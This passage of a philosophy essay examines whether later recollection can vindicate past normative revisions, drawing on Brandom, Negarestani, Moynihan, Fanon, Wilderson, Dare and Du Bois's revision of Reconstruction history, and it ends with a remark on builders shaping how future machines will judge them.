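Judges recollect before they decide, so recollection can guide a choice to some extent. Cardozo had to publish reasons that other judges could compare with the old cases, so he couldn't rule for MacPherson on a whim or just because he liked him. If Ruth had to write an opinion before giving up C, she might notice that she was about to contradict something she had said about responsibility a week earlier.

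It gives much less guidance when both options would pass. Suppose Ruth tosses a coin to choose between dropping C and dropping B, the claim that whoever gives and asks for reasons is human. If she drops C, the teacher can say fifty years later that the town had always cared about reasons. If she drops B, a different teacher can say that the town had always known that kinship matters more than cleverness, and that Ruth kept a stranger from talking it out of this. Either history would satisfy a class, so being able to tell one afterwards doesn't show that Ruth chose well.

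Someone recollecting a history can condemn part of it. In 1896 the United States Supreme Court allowed Louisiana to require separate railway carriages for black and white passengers. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that the constitution was colour-blind. In 1954 the court ruled against segregated schools. A lawyer can now tell a history that runs from the Fourteenth Amendment, which promised equal protection of the laws in 1868, through Harlan's dissent to the 1954 ruling. In that history, the decades of legal segregation count as a departure from a norm that was in force throughout.

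Someone who condemns the past needs a norm that doesn't come entirely from what people have done, however slight its other source. Otherwise, nobody could ever find that they had got all of it wrong. Brandom makes condemnation harder in *A Spirit of Trust* by asking people to be magnanimous towards their predecessors. Where they can't find a norm at work in what those predecessors did, they should confess this as their own failure and trust that their successors will do better. That is a good attitude to take towards a muddled judge, but someone who finds no reason in a massacre may have understood it perfectly well and have no failure to confess.

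Moynihan can avoid this problem in a way that Brandom can't. He attacks theodicy, the attempt to show that everything that happens is ultimately for the best, and also the opposite view, that "just" is only a name for whatever happens. He can reject both because he thinks an ideal keeps its authority however rarely people live up to it. On that view, Ruth's town could have been wrong from its foundation. But then the town is wrong because it falls short of the ideal, and the history adds only an account of how badly people followed that ideal.

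### Who gets to tell the history

In 2025 Negarestani accused Land of treating whatever wins as justified because it won. The retrospective reading exposes Negarestani to a version of the same charge, since the people who tell the history of a revision are mostly those who fared well in it.

In her Glass Bead essay on inhumanism, Nina Power quotes Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and writer from Martinique, on a supposed victory for reason. Scientists had finally conceded that black people had the same anatomy and tissues as white people. Fanon found that this changed little, because on some points "the white man remained intractable". A historian of science could truthfully record the concession as progress, but Fanon would tell the history of the same event differently, with reason leaving whenever he came into the room.

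Power also discusses a more radical claim by the American writer Frank B. Wilderson III, that no narrative of redemption is available for the suffering of black people. In Wilderson's view, such a narrative requires someone who once had a standing, lost it and might regain it, and slavery left no such standing to regain. He adds that other people's stories of redemption make sense only by contrast with someone who is shut out of them. If he is right, a recollection could never include everybody.

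Wilderson's claim that a story cannot move from slavery to freedom is hard to accept as it stands, because Frederick Douglass gave his 1845 autobiography that shape. Wilderson could reply that legal freedom left the exclusion in place. A more modest version of his point is harder to answer. A teacher who presents slavery as a mistake that taught a nation the meaning of freedom turns the people who suffered it into a lesson for everyone else.

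Eleanor Dare's *The Upper Ontology of the World* (2019) responds to Negarestani's essay and asks who or what gets to count as human. She thinks the answer has always been political, and one of her examples bears closely on the common-law model. The Fourteenth Amendment was meant to protect former slaves, but Dare quotes the legal scholar Adam Winkler's finding that between 1868 and 1912 the Supreme Court ruled on 28 cases about the rights of African Americans and 312 about the rights of corporations. A judge in 1912 who looked for the amendment's purpose in those cases could have treated every precedent fairly and still gotten it wrong, because going to court costs money and companies had more of it.

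Dare also borrows Donna Haraway's phrase "God-trick" for a view from above presented as if it came from nowhere. She applies it to a textbook diagram that sorts everything into categories, but it would also fit someone who thought the history he tells came from no particular place or time. By contrast, she cites the scholar Vanessa Watts, who describes a tradition in which land is alive and thinks, and people draw their ability to act from it. Someone in that tradition might agree with Moynihan about what Europeans invented and when, but describe the same events as a long process of forgetting.

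Negarestani's best reply is that people can criticise exclusion only by appealing to norms that are open to everyone. Power's essay includes a photograph of marchers in Memphis in March 1968, facing troops with bayonets and wearing placards that read "I am a man". They were claiming a standing that anyone ought to recognise. If every group had its own norms, the troops could have answered that theirs were different. Power herself argues that racism and sexism are obstacles to reason. She takes the term "obstacle" from the French philosopher Gaston Bachelard, who thought science advanced by getting past things earlier scientists had taken for facts. She concludes that the people shut out by those who spoke for reason are now the best placed to reinvent it.

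The reply holds for the marchers, but "open to everyone" can mean either that a norm applies to everyone or that everyone helps decide what it requires. Dare's question is mostly about who decides. The company's panel in Ruth's town could apply the same test of reasoning to everyone and still have written a test that only people like themselves would pass.

The reply also counts against the retrospective reading it was meant to defend. The marchers' claim was sound when they made it, before anyone knew the outcome. It would have been just as sound if the movement had been crushed and the authorities' descendants had written all the history. So later recollection can't have made the claim sound, although it can help people see that it was.

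### Answering to future judges

Brandom would say that the grandchildren don't have the last word either, because later people will judge their history in turn. In the Vienna lectures he discusses Hegel's Master, who claims authority but accepts no responsibility to anyone. Brandom thinks this is incoherent, because committing oneself to something means accepting a standard one might fail to meet. The Master accepts no such standard, so he can't really commit himself to anything. A common-law judge, by contrast, answers to the earlier cases she interprets and to later judges, who may decide that she interpreted them badly.

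Future judges can't object to anything now, however, and they may turn out to be worse than we are. Their verdicts will also be open to review, and so on without end. If each verdict got all its authority from the next, no verdict would ever have any. Future judges must therefore base their verdicts on something besides the opinions of later judges.

American historians provide a possible example. In the early twentieth century, most of them followed William Dunning of Columbia University, who taught that giving freed slaves the vote after the Civil War had been a disaster. White politicians used this history to defend keeping black people from the polls. In *Black Reconstruction* (1935), W. E. B. Du Bois told it differently, pointing to the public schools and new state constitutions that black voters and legislators had helped to create. Most white historians ignored him for decades, but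 by the 1970s the profession had largely come to agree with him.

The survivors' history was eventually rejected because documents that contradicted it still existed, and because people it had slighted were able to read them and publish. This is a real constraint that a mere story doesn't have. Negarestani's 2025 demand that people keep a record of each revision, so that others can contest it, is a way of securing this constraint. But the constraint comes from the evidence and the critics, and they needn't be in the future. Du Bois could have persuaded the historians of 1935 if they had been willing to listen. Their successors did listen, but by then most of the people who had lost their votes were dead.

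The constraint is weaker in the case that interests Moynihan most. He says that if there are ever posthuman minds, they will be "bound to remember and recollect us as their veritable past", and that we should try to raise something that will have made us worth remembering. They might remember us without approving, as people remember the slave trade. But if we build them, we also influence what they will approve of. A company that trained its machines to admire its founders could expect a very favourable history, but that history would do little to vindicate the founders. The builders could give the machines arguments from the project's opponents, but they would still decide which arguments to include.
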